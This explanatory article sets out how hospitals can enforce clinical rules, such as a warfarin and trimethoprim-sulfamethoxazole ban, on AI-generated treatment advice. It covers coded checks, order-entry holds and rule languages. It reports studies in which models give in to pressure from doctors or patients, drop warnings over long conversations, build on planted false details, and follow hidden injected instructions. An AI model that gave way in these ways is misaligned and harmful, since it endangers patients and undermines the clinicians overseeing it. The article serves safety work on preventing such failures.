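# Keeping Clinical Rules Enforced When AI Generates Recommendations in Hospitals

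## What a clinical rule is, and what makes it binding

A clinical rule states what clinicians must do, must not do, or may do only within a limit for patients who meet a given condition. An example is "If the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not give amoxicillin." Hospitals have long used software to check new orders against such rules. Language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting likely continuations, now also write treatment recommendations, in ordinary prose and on almost any question. Adding a rule to a model's instructions takes a minute, but making it hold for every patient it concerns requires further work, most of it outside the model.

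### Records, orders and decision support

The electronic health record is the hospital's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, allergies, current drugs, laboratory results, and the notes that doctors and nurses type. Some of this information is in structured fields, which a program can look up directly, while the notes are free text. Order entry is the part of the record where clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments. Under the definition in *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, the system then sends the order directly to whoever must carry it out, such as the pharmacy or the laboratory. Nearly every drug a hospital patient receives is ordered this way, which is why so much checking happens at order entry.

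Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, checks or recommendations, usually within the patient record or order-entry system. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes traditional CDS as a set of IF-THEN rules, an engine that applies them to the patient's data, and a screen that shows the clinician the result.

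Computerized clinical decision support (CDS) is about fifty years old. The systems of the 1970s were separate from other hospital software, took a lot of time to use and were seldom used outside universities. People were already asking who would be at fault when a doctor followed bad advice from a computer. *Personalizing Drug Selection Using Advanced Clinical Decision Support* quotes McDonald, who in 1988 named automatic computer review of the medical record as one of the main benefits to expect from electronic data. By 2013, an estimated 41% of US hospitals with electronic records also had CDS, according to Sutton and colleagues. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* notes that most CDS in hospitals today still consists of rule-based alerts.

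A rule can reach the clinician as advice, a soft alert or a hard stop, in increasing order of strength. Advice is only text, such as a guideline passage or a sentence in a model's answer. A soft alert is a warning that the clinician can dismiss, usually with one click. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a further authorised step, such as a call to a pharmacist. An override occurs when a clinician decides to proceed against a rule and the system records the decision.

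People use these terms loosely. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reserves "hard stop" for a complete block and uses "nearly hard stop" for one that lets the order through if the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that it is necessary. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies "hard stop" to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, so an alert that only requires ticking "yes" would qualify. A hospital that buys a product with hard stops should ask whether clinicians can override them, and how.

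### A patient on warfarin

Warfarin is a blood thinner that people with an irregular heartbeat or an artificial heart valve take to prevent clots. The gap between too low a dose and too high a dose is narrow, so clinicians keep checking the INR, a blood test result that shows how slowly the blood clots, and commonly aim for a value between 2 and 3.

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim, raises the INR in patients taking warfarin. It inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) collects studies of the bleeding associated with this interaction. Among warfarin users aged 65 or older, one study found an odds ratio of 2.70 for a hospital stay with bleeding. Another found that the odds of a recent prescription for this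 antibiotic were 3.84 times as high among older patients in hospital with bleeding from the upper gut. These are associations, and the exact size of the risk is uncertain, but both studies link the antibiotic to bleeding. The patient looks fine on the day of the order, but in a study that followed the risk over time, it peaked six to ten days after the antibiotic was started.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat comes in with a urinary tract infection. The laboratory grows a bacterium that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole kills. Her doctor asks the model what to prescribe, and it recommends that antibiotic at a correct dose, cites the laboratory result and suggests a follow-up visit. The answer sounds competent and contains no false statements, but it doesn't mention the warfarin. The hospital has a rule that a patient taking warfarin must not be given trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole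 unless a pharmacist has approved the combination.

### Why an instruction is no guarantee

A language model's input is one long text containing the hospital's standing instructions, extracts from the patient's record and the doctor's question. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

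If someone has put the warfarin rule into the instructions, it becomes a few more words of the model's input. It makes the model less likely, often much less likely, to recommend the forbidden drug, but no step checks the finished answer against the rule and blocks violations. The drug list may have been cut off, or warfarin may appear only in an old note under a brand name, while the laboratory result makes this antibiotic the likely next word.

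*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with one to twelve instructions at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and scored the answers with fixed code. On average, the models followed a single instruction about 72% of the time, and each added instruction reduced that rate to 92.2% of its previous level. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The strongest model followed every instruction in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Asking the models to plan before writing did not change that threshold.

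These were artificial constraints, and a ban on one drug is probably easier to follow than a ban on a letter. Pass rates stayed at roughly 80 to 90 percent for some instructions that did not require tracking throughout the answer. Later models may well do better, but a higher pass rate would still not guarantee compliance. At 99 percent, a model would break a rule that applies to a thousand patients a year in ten cases, and nothing in those ten answers would distinguish them from the rest.

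Making the model repeatable doesn't help much. Vasileva tested the models on the setting that always picks the most probable next fragment of text, which should make them deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. They failed anyway, because a deterministic system can still be wrong every time. The advantage of a coded rule is that a pharmacist can read its condition beforehand and work out what it will do with any given patient.

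In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) at Soroti University in Uganda describe a small diagnostic assistant that runs on a laptop. They did not want it to answer questions about doses, and reasoned that a model of that size, if asked for the gentamicin dose of a three-kilogram newborn, would ordinarily give a number whatever its instructions were. So they wrote a program that screens the clinician's question before the model starts and refuses questions about doses. On 21 test questions, it correctly refused nine and passed twelve. The test was tiny, and real clinicians will phrase things in ways the program has no pattern for. The argument for the design is stronger than the evidence, because anyone can test a refusal written in code, and it stays the same when the hospital retrains or replaces the model.

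### Four conditions

A rule is binding when software checks it in every relevant case, the model cannot switch it off, the rule can stop or hold the action, and it leaves a record.

Software can apply a rule to "every relevant case" only if it can tell which cases are relevant. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule meant to get patients vaccinated after removal of the spleen. It fired when the operation appeared on the patient's problem list, a structured field. Of the patients whose record mentioned the operation, 71% did not have it on that list, so the rule missed them even though it ran as designed. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) reports that a rule-based prescription checker found none of the true risks in special populations, because facts such as poor kidney function and frailty were mostly recorded in notes and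 laboratory reports.

Keeping the rule outside the model's control means that other software decides when the check runs, fetches the data and gives the verdict. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) applies this separation to medical devices. The model may propose an operation, but fixed logic in the gateway determines what a proposal can contain and what it can cause. Giving the model a drug-interaction checker as a tool is not enough if the model can choose whether to call it. The check is also unreliable if the model types in the drug list, because any drug it omits goes unchecked.

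Unlike a comment on an order, a rule can stop or hold it. *The Missing Layer* (2026) gives an example specification for a dosing assistant. Before making any dosing recommendation, the system compares the drug with the patient's allergies and current medicines. If it finds a match, it blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-severity queue.

The record, or audit log, should hold the inputs, the version of the rule, the verdict and what the clinician did next. Without it, nobody can tell whether a rule never fired because no case arose or because someone disabled it in an update. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems that coordinate care, comes close to meeting all four conditions. Every action that changes anything must pass a fixed sequence of gates, which can approve, return, veto or escalate it, and the system records each verdict.

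The conditions sort the common set-ups as follows.

| Condition | Rule in the prompt | Dismissible alert | Check at order entry that can hold the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks every relevant case | No | Yes, where the data are in structured fields | Yes, where the data are in structured fields |
| The model cannot switch it off | No | Yes | Yes |
| It can stop or hold the action | No | Only until someone clicks it away | Yes |
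| It leaves a record | Only the answer itself | Usually, as an override | Yes, if the log keeps the rule version and verdict |

The dismissible alert fails only one condition for being binding, but override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. The check at order entry binds only the orders that go through it, so a doctor who reads the model's advice and phones a prescription to an outside pharmacy bypasses it. A binding rule also catches only what its writers thought of. This may partly explain why fixed rules in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) lowered the share of episodes with a high-severity error only from 19.4% to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

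### Where the rule can act

A hospital can apply the rule to the woman on warfarin at three points. Before the model writes, a rule executor (deterministic software that applies coded rules to structured patient data) can find warfarin on her drug list and remove the antibiotic from the options given to the model. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) goes further by having a rule executor make the guideline decisions, while the model only interprets the record and words the answer. After the model writes, an output check can search the draft for the antibiotic and withhold the draft if it appears, and the system then passes the case to a clinician (a handoff). Finally, when the doctor orders the antibiotic, the order-entry system can hold the order.

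These checks work on different material. The rule executor has her drug list but not the model's answer, so it can miss a drug that the model names but wasn't offered. The output check has the answer but must identify the drug from prose, where it may appear as Bactrim, TMP-SMX or "the same antibiotic as last time". At order entry, both drugs are catalogue codes, and the check also covers orders made without a model. But by then the doctor has read a persuasive recommendation and perhaps told the patient about it.

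### Which rules suit enforcement

Hospitals have to be selective about which clinical rules they enforce. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination, and a hospital that put a hard stop on every such combination would halt work on its wards. The set of guideline recommendations is even larger. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected 32,155 of them, and an automatic filter marked 6,632 as safety-critical.

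The good candidates have a condition that software can evaluate from data the record reliably holds, a clear action, and exceptions few enough to list. Known allergies, dose ceilings, a short list of dangerous drug combinations, and patient identity all qualify. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites a safety goal from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, of using at least two patient identifiers. Comparing two identifiers needs no medical judgement. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules fit where a wrong extrapolation would do more harm than a missing recommendation. In their design for antibiotic prescribing, giving no recommendation counts as a correct output when information is missing or contradictory.

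The remaining advice is guidance, whose conditions contain words like "suitable", "unstable" or "consider". Experts can turn some of it into checkable rules. *ClinGuard* replaces "hemodynamic instability" with measurable conditions, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two trainee clinical psychologists reduced their judgement of mental-health chatbots to four checks, one of which sets a boundary on medication advice. Each conversion loses some of the original meaning. For example, a patient whose pressure is 66 mmHg and falling does not meet the blood-pressure condition.

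The warfarin rule is a borderline case. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for the children's liquid form, *BACTRIM sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim PEDIATRIC SUSPENSION*, lists allergy to the drug and use with dofetilide, a heart-rhythm medicine, among its contraindications, but not use with warfarin. For patients taking warfarin, it recommends monitoring the INR and a related clotting test, as does another FDA label for Bactrim. A ban on prescribing the two drugs together is therefore the hospital's own decision, and an absolute ban would be wrong for some patients. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with HIV patients.

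Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, set out the choice as a decision table. They recommend using another antibiotic if a suitable one exists, and otherwise cutting the warfarin dose by 10 to 25 percent and checking the INR more often. Software can establish that the woman takes warfarin and that she is over 65, which is another entry in the table, but someone who knows the case has to judge whether another antibiotic would suit her infection. The hospital's rule therefore requires only that the order be held for a pharmacist, which can be enforced, and leaves the choice of antibiotic to judgement.

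## How fluent recommendations get past a rule

The answer that recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a woman on warfarin broke the hospital's rule because it left out one fact. A model can also break the rule when its input includes every relevant fact, or after it has first given the right answer. These failures need different remedies, because completing the drug list won't stop a model from dropping its warning when a senior doctor objects.

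*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) sorts unsafe clinical answers into eight classes and cites a published finding for each. Several figures below come from that list. The studies behind these figures used different models, cases and definitions of harm, so a hospital can't use the percentages to predict which failure it will see most often.

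The mix of violations also varies by model. Wu and colleagues at Duke University ran five models without outside checks on 200 synthetic cases, 25 in each class. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, broke at least one safety rule in 76% of the medication-safety cases. Meditron 7B, a model trained on medical text, did so in 88% of the cases testing for invented information, but in 24% when the cases came from real records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 11% of all the synthetic cases, with no dominant class. Some of these rules concern an answer's format or supporting evidence, so a violation did not always mean the medical advice was bad.

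### The wrong branch of the guideline

A treatment guideline gives different advice for different patient circumstances. In the decision table by Malone and colleagues, closer INR monitoring is for patients with no suitable alternative antibiotic. Suppose the laboratory has reported an alternative that would work for the woman with the urinary infection. The model lists her warfarin, mentions the interaction, and recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole "with close INR monitoring". Its facts are right, but it has given the advice meant for patients who have no alternative.

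A program that runs the table must check for alternatives before it can recommend monitoring. A model has no such fixed sequence, and because advice to monitor the INR is common in writing about this pair of drugs, it may recommend monitoring without checking for alternatives first. This error is harder to catch than an answer that omits the warfarin, because a doctor who skims the answer for the interaction will find it mentioned.

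Few studies isolate this error. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on a 2026 benchmark built from cases that could not have been in the models' training data. Wu and colleagues list the benchmark under departures from guidelines, but a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as misapplied knowledge. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, from 2024, used thousands of real cases to test whether open-access models followed guidelines and instructions, and whether their answers changed with the order of the information. It found the models unsuitable for autonomous decisions on all of these counts. Those models are long out of date, and current ones probably do better. Changing the order of the facts is still a good test, since a coded rule gives the same output whichever laboratory result comes first. The rule executor in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* removes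 the problem because the model no longer chooses which branch to follow.

### Missed and invented facts

A fact can be in the model's input and still have no effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which every model tested missed the textbook interaction between metoprolol and verapamil, two heart drugs that together can slow the heartbeat dangerously. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review by Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025), describes a test in which GPT-4 detected interactions with promising accuracy in scenarios involving 20 commonly prescribed drugs, but occasionally missed a critical one. Occasional misses are a problem because a doctor who has read fifty correct answers has little reason to check the next one.

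PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, a trade-press account, reports severe errors in 22% of cases and attributes most of the harm to omissions. An omission leaves no false sentence for a reader or a program to find. Software can tell that an answer should have mentioned warfarin only if it has the patient's drug list from another source.

A model's fabrication often begins with a false detail in the input. Suppose the doctor's question says that the woman took the same two drugs together last year with a stable INR, but nothing in her record supports this. The model has no other access to her history, so it continues from the claim and may give her "previous tolerance" as a reason to go ahead. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in which six models produced fabricated clinical content at rates of 50 to 82% when given clinical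 cases with planted false details. Ordinary questions should lead to less fabrication because the study planted these details deliberately, but real records do contain errors that staff copy from one note to the next.

The software around the model can also introduce the false detail. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a research system that estimates whether a heart patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. When the risk is high enough, a language model writes a three-sentence alert. Boulanger found that the code preparing the model's input described every change in a measurement as "rising", so a falling troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) reached the model as a rising one. An alert that accurately repeated this input would misstate the patient's condition. The system's fabrication check compares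 numbers, so it could not detect the incorrect word.

How often a model invents things is also a poor measure of danger unless someone grades the inventions by severity. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported. They graded the answers by severity, reasoning that a clinician would act differently on a made-up treatment protocol than on a made-up citation. A simple count scores an invented history of safe use the same as an invented journal reference, although the first is far worse for the woman on warfarin.

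### Pressure from the user

A doctor who gets an unwelcome warning from the model can argue, "Cardiology has cleared this and she's in pain, just give me the dose." The argument becomes part of the model's input and can make it more likely to give the doctor the answer she wants. Training may add to this effect, because developers tune models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with.

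Omar's 2025 preprint from Mount Sinai in New York, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, reports a test of 20 models on more than ten million clinical scenarios involving safety or ethical dilemmas. Each case appeared in a neutral form and under six kinds of social pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, apparently a later version of the same preprint, lists the pressures as authority, transfer of responsibility, urgency, threat, conformity and depersonalization. Some cases were invented vignettes with one safe and one unsafe option, and others were real discharge recommendations to which the researchers had added an unsafe, contradictory request.

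Wu and colleagues report that pressure raised the rate of harmful decisions by about two-thirds, from 9.6% to 16%. The rate without pressure was already more than half the rate with it. Neither figure shows how often harmful decisions occur on hospital wards, because the researchers built the cases around a harmful choice.

Patients can also pressure a model into recommending care that doctors are advised to avoid. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated 1,875 emergency-department encounters in which a patient tried to persuade one of 20 models to provide such care, using three scenarios from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. The models gave in to 38.8% of requests for imaging and 25.0% of requests for opioids. All the persuasion tactics had similar success rates, between 30% and 36%, so training a model to resist one tactic may not help with the others.

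Individual models varied widely around the averages, from never giving in to giving in every time, and general capability did not reliably predict which would resist. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* with partly conflicting results, in which larger models tended to accept fewer false medical claims, with exceptions. Appeals to authority made the models more likely to accept such claims, whereas most other fallacious framings made them less likely to. A hospital would have to test its own model under pressure, and again after each update.

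A model that holds firm against every objection will sometimes be wrong, because the hospital's rule allows the combination once a pharmacist has approved it. If the doctor types that the pharmacist has agreed, the model must accept or reject the claim without verifying it. An order-entry system can check for the approval in a field that only a pharmacist can fill in.

### Drift over a long conversation

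A model can lose a warning even when nobody disputes it. Suppose it correctly advises against trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in its first reply. The doctor then asks about the culture, the patient's kidney function and her discharge date, and finally requests a discharge letter that includes the prescription. The model writes a letter prescribing the same antibiotic. By then the warning is a small part of a long input, and some systems shorten or drop older messages to make room. The model's own replies are also part of the input, so an error in one reply can affect the next.

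Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of medical conversations in which safety scores fell from 9.5 to 5.5 over successive turns. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine frontier models keep a correct first diagnosis as the user's pressure increases. Several models showed large gaps between how often their first diagnosis was correct and how often they kept a correct diagnosis under pressure, so a high rate of correct first diagnoses did not mean that a model would keep them.

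This evidence does not separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of pressure. Xiao and colleagues raised the pressure deliberately, and Wu and colleagues put sustained pressure and the gradual loss of earlier context in one class. It is therefore uncertain how much a long but friendly conversation weakens a rule. Either way, a test with one question and one scored answer would miss the problem. A check at order entry avoids it because the check uses the order and the drug list, not the conversation.

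### Directives labelled as general information

Some systems apply looser rules to general information than to treatment advice. A pharmacist may need to review a prescription for a specific patient, but not a leaflet about urinary infections. If the model labels its own output as information or advice, nothing ensures that the label matches the content, because the label is also generated text.

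An answer headed "About urinary tract infections" might say that adults usually take one double-strength tablet of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day for three days. The sentence is general, but a doctor who has just asked about a 74-year-old with a urinary infection will read it as a recommendation with a dose. If the warfarin check runs only on answers labelled as treatment, it will not run on this one.

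Wu and colleagues required each model to attach a structured card to its answer, stating the answer's type, such as general education, a treatment recommendation or a diagnosis. One of their rules searches the text for doses, prescribing language and definite diagnoses that do not fit the declared type. Two related rules prohibit giving treatment recommendations or diagnoses directly to patients and require clear wording when a patient should seek care. On 200 cases derived from real records, the three rules together fired 14 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22 times for Google's Gemma 4 and 105 times for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Wu and colleagues report only these combined counts, so we don't know how many were for mislabelled directives.

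### Missing statements of uncertainty

If the model has no current drug list for the woman, a safe answer includes that fact before any recommendation. A fluent answer may leave it out, and the recommendation then looks to the doctor the same as one based on a full record.

Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, who found that medical disclaimers in model output fell from 26.3% to 0.97% across model generations. But a disclaimer is a weak way to express uncertainty, because "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer about warfarin is good or bad. A specific statement such as "I can't see her current medicines" would change what the doctor does next, and counts of disclaimers do not measure how often models say that.

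MedROAD V3 illustrates two ways of handling such statements. Its design required tentative wording, such as "findings consistent with early cardiogenic shock" instead of a flat statement that the patient is in shock. However, the prompt in the version Boulanger evaluated does not ask for tentative wording, and no later step checks for definite wording. The design also required a notice that the text is machine-generated and needs a physician's review. Boulanger relies on the program that writes the alert into the patient's record to add this notice. Boulanger considers this method more reliable because the notice appears whatever the model writes.

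### Rules in prompts and retrieved guidelines

The obvious response to all these failures is to put the rule in the prompt and tell the model to apply it. MedROAD V3 was designed to handle drug interactions this way. If a patient's active medicines included a known interaction, such as the heart drug amiodarone with warfarin, the model was supposed to add a fourth sentence to its alert.

The software that Boulanger evaluated can't do this, for three separate reasons. Its standing instructions omit the interaction rule. The model doesn't receive a medication list, so it couldn't apply the rule even if the instructions included it. And the program that checks the output accepts only answers of exactly three sentences, so if the model did warn about the warfarin in a fourth sentence, the program would replace the answer with a standard template that contains nothing about drugs.

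Boulanger reports these gaps, and the evaluation used stored research records, so no patient was at risk. But hospital staff who read only the design would think they had a warfarin rule. The alerts would not reveal the mistake, because a neat three-sentence alert looks the same whether the rule ran and found nothing or never existed.

Even when the model has the drug list, a rule in the prompt has no more force than the doctor's objection or a false detail from an old note. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can also hide malicious instructions there. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such attacks on medical advice succeeded 94.4% of the time.

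Retrieval is a more elaborate version of the same approach. Before the model answers, software searches a library of guidelines and adds the most relevant passages to the input. This helps when the model's knowledge is old or vague. Boulanger reports that in the previous version of MedROAD, mandatory web searches to verify clinical content cut hallucinations from about 10% to about 3% and dosing errors by 50 to 60%, but responses took three to five times as long. Two physicians who reviewed 50 cases from that version found that 4% of its citations were invented or wrong and another 7% slightly misdescribed the paper. MedROAD V3 does not run these searches, and Boulanger warns against assuming that its hallucination rate is also about 3%.

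When retrieval fails to apply a clinical rule, the search is often the cause. The doctor asked about a urinary infection, so the software retrieves guidance on urinary infections, in which trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a standard choice. The warning about bleeding may be in a document on warfarin that the search never returns. Even if the search returns both passages, the model still has to combine them correctly, and it can follow the wrong branch of the rule or change its answer when the doctor objects, as before. Retrieval changes what the model is likely to write, but it does not stop an order from going through.

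Prompts and retrieval are still worth having. When the model breaks the rule less often, the later checks stop fewer recommendations and interrupt doctors and pharmacists less.

### Antibiotic choices compared with clinicians' choices

Doctors also break rules, and in one comparison they did so more often than a model. In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) studied 493 admissions to the internal medicine department of an emergency hospital in Bucharest between 2020 and 2024. All the patients had received antibiotics within 24 hours, which doctors chose before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. On 7 February 2026, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 structured data from each admission and a summary of local bacteria and their resistance, then asked it for a regimen, which no clinician saw.

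A program then scored both regimens against three rules of antibiotic stewardship, which aims to slow the spread of resistance by avoiding unnecessary broad-spectrum drugs. Each rule forbids one class of drug unless the record contains a specified reason, such as septic shock, a recent hospital stay or a known resistant infection. The classes are carbapenems, drugs active against *Pseudomonas*, and drugs active against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*.

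| Drug class used without a documented reason | Clinicians | GPT-5.2 | Only the clinicians broke the rule | Only the model broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 84 (17.0%) | 24 (4.9%) | 76 | 16 |
| Carbapenem | 39 (7.9%) | 9 (1.8%) | 36 | 6 |
| Active against *Pseudomonas* | 31 (6.3%) | 2 (0.4%) | 30 | 1 |
| Active against MRSA | 36 (7.3%) | 17 (3.4%) | 32 | 13 |

Each admission has two regimens, one from the clinicians and one from the model, so the informative cases are those in which only one regimen broke a rule. Of these 92 admissions, the clinicians' regimen broke a rule in 76 and the model's in 16. Both regimens broke a rule in another eight admissions, and neither did in 393. A split of 76 to 16 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

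Narrower drugs are a poor choice if they fail to kill the bacteria. Laboratory results made it possible to check this for 158 admissions. The model's and the clinicians' regimens were both active against the bacterium in 87 of them, and neither was in 38. Only the model's regimen was active in 23, and only the clinicians' in 10. This favours the model, but doctors order cultures more readily for some patients than for others, so the 158 admissions may not represent the rest.

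Antonie and colleagues suggest that the table makes the model look better than it was. When a summary gives no explicit reason for a broad-spectrum drug, a model tends to make the standard guideline choice, which scores well under the rules. The clinicians were treating patients with incomplete information, and a patient with a severe infection can die if the drug is too narrow. A doctor may also have seen something at the bedside that nobody wrote down. The scoring treated anything undocumented as absent, so a decision based on it counted as a violation.

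Later information may also have helped the model. Its data covered the whole first 24 hours, and staff may have recorded some signs of severity after the doctor had chosen a treatment. The summary of local resistance covered the full calendar year, including bacteria that the laboratory found after some patients had been treated.

The study can't show that patients would have done better on the model's regimens, because no patient was treated on the model's advice. In 70% of admissions the two regimens had no drug in common, so following the model would have changed treatment substantially. In five admissions the model recommended no antibiotic, and the study can't show whether that would have been safe. The research team wrote the three rules for this comparison, and they were not hospital policy. None of them concerns drug interactions. More than a third of the patients had atrial fibrillation,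 an irregular heartbeat for which people often take warfarin, yet a regimen that was dangerous with warfarin would have passed as long as it avoided the three classes.

The result undercuts the assumption that a model's recommendation is more likely to break a rule than a doctor's own order. But 24 of the model's regimens still broke a rule, so the result is no reason to leave the rules unenforced. The scoring program identified all 108 violating regimens, the clinicians' and the model's, from structured data. The same code could have held any of them at order entry, but a patient in septic shock can't wait long for an antibiotic, so a rule of this kind would need a way for clinicians to override it quickly.

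## Turning a medical rule into code

The hospital's rule prohibits giving trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient taking warfarin unless a pharmacist has approved the combination. A pharmacist can follow this rule as written, but a program can't, because the rule doesn't define "taking", list the products that count as either drug, or specify what to do when nobody has asked which medicines a patient takes. Someone has to settle these points before the software starts checking orders.

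### From a sentence to its parts

*MedGuideX* (2026) describes software that turns guidelines into Python functions. A language model extracts from each recommendation the patient group, the clinical condition, the action, any exceptions and the grade of evidence. The software discards recommendations that name no concrete action or don't fit the form "if this condition, then this action". A rule that has to stop a real order needs more detail, starting with a trigger, which is the event that makes the software run the check.

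The warfarin rule has to run on orders for either warfarin or the antibiotic, including changes and renewals. The danger is the same whether a doctor adds the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin or starts warfarin in a patient already taking the antibiotic, and a rule triggered only by antibiotic orders would miss the second case.

Records store drugs as catalogue codes, often with a separate code for each strength, form and brand. The rule refers to a value set, which is a named list of codes to be treated as equivalent. The list for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole must include codes for the tablets, the children's suspension and the infusion. If it omits the infusion, the rule will miss some of the sickest patients.

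The warfarin rule has no numerical threshold, which makes it easier to code than most. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language Technical Example*, a tutorial, starts from a sentence that is harder to code, about adults who had an outpatient visit during a study period and have an elevated A1C (a blood test for long-term sugar levels). "Adult", "study period" and "elevated" all need values, and the A1C threshold also needs a unit. Laboratories report A1C as a percentage or in mmol/mol, and 6.5% equals 48 mmol/mol. Without a unit, a threshold of 6.5 would mark practically every result in mmol/mol as elevated.

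The rule needs a time window because warfarin keeps acting for days after the last tablet. A patient who stopped it yesterday should still count as taking it. The exception also needs limits, so that a pharmacist's approval of a three-day course does not cover a repeat prescription next month. Finally, the rule must specify how restrictive its action is, which here is a hold that a pharmacist can release.

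In readable pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
RULE     warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
VERSION  1.0   VALID FROM 1 October 2026   REVIEW BY 1 October 2027

RUN WHEN a clinician places, changes or renews an order for a drug in
         WARFARIN_PRODUCTS or TRIMETHOPRIM_SULFAMETHOXAZOLE_PRODUCTS

other_drug =        (the drug of the pair that is not in this order)
  TRUE      if the drug list or current orders show it as active,
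            or as stopped within the last 7 days
  FALSE     if neither shows it, and staff have confirmed the
            drug list during this visit or admission
  UNKNOWN   in every other case, including a list that fails to load

approved =
  TRUE      if a pharmacist has approved this pair for this order
  FALSE     in every other case

DECIDE, using the first line that fits:
  approved   is TRUE      ->  ALLOW
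  other_drug is TRUE      ->  HOLD and send to a pharmacist
  other_drug is FALSE     ->  ALLOW
  other_drug is UNKNOWN   ->  HOLD and ask whether the patient takes it

RECORD   rule version, data used, verdict, what the clinician did next
```

The seven days are a placeholder, and the hospital's pharmacists would have to set the actual number. The approval deliberately has no "unknown" value. If the system can't find an approval, it treats the combination as unapproved, because wrongly assuming approval would release the order.

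### The rule languages

Hospital staff still have to translate the pseudocode into code the record system can run. The oldest standard language for this is Arden Syntax, which a standards body first published in April 1992. Health Level Seven (HL7), the organisation behind the main standards for exchanging health data, has maintained it since. A program in Arden Syntax is called a Medical Logic Module, and according to HL7's *Arden Syntax:Implementation Guide:Syntax Description*, each module holds enough knowledge to make one decision.

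A module consists of labelled slots. The evoke slot holds the trigger, the data slot fetches the patient's data, the logic slot tests the condition, and the action slot contains the response. HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Version 3.0* (2023) also requires slots for the version, author, institution, responsible specialist and validation status, so the rule and its documentation stay in one file. The evoke slot can start a module after a delay, so a few days after a patient starts both drugs, a hospital could check whether anyone has measured her INR.

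Arden Syntax also has fuzzy operators, which let a value partly meet a condition. They soften sharp cut-offs like the blood-pressure limit that a patient at 66 mmHg narrowly fails to meet. The standard's sample modules include a fever calculation written both with a sharp cut-off and with fuzzy logic. A partial result is useful for a warning, but an order is either held or released, so someone still has to choose the point at which the software acts.

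The main weakness of the older versions was data access. Each module contained queries written for one hospital's database, so any other hospital had to rewrite them. Version 3.0 can read data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's common format for patient records.

PROforma, a language from the 1990s, represents a whole guideline as a network of decisions, actions, enquiries that collect missing information, and plans that group the other tasks. This suits care that runs over several days. For the woman on warfarin, a PROforma plan could ask about alternative antibiotics, choose one, adjust the warfarin dose if needed and schedule the next INR. The enquiry is useful here because it makes finding out a missing fact a normal step of the guideline. However, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational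 Model*, list PROforma and Arden Syntax among the frameworks that need extensive manual work by specialists.

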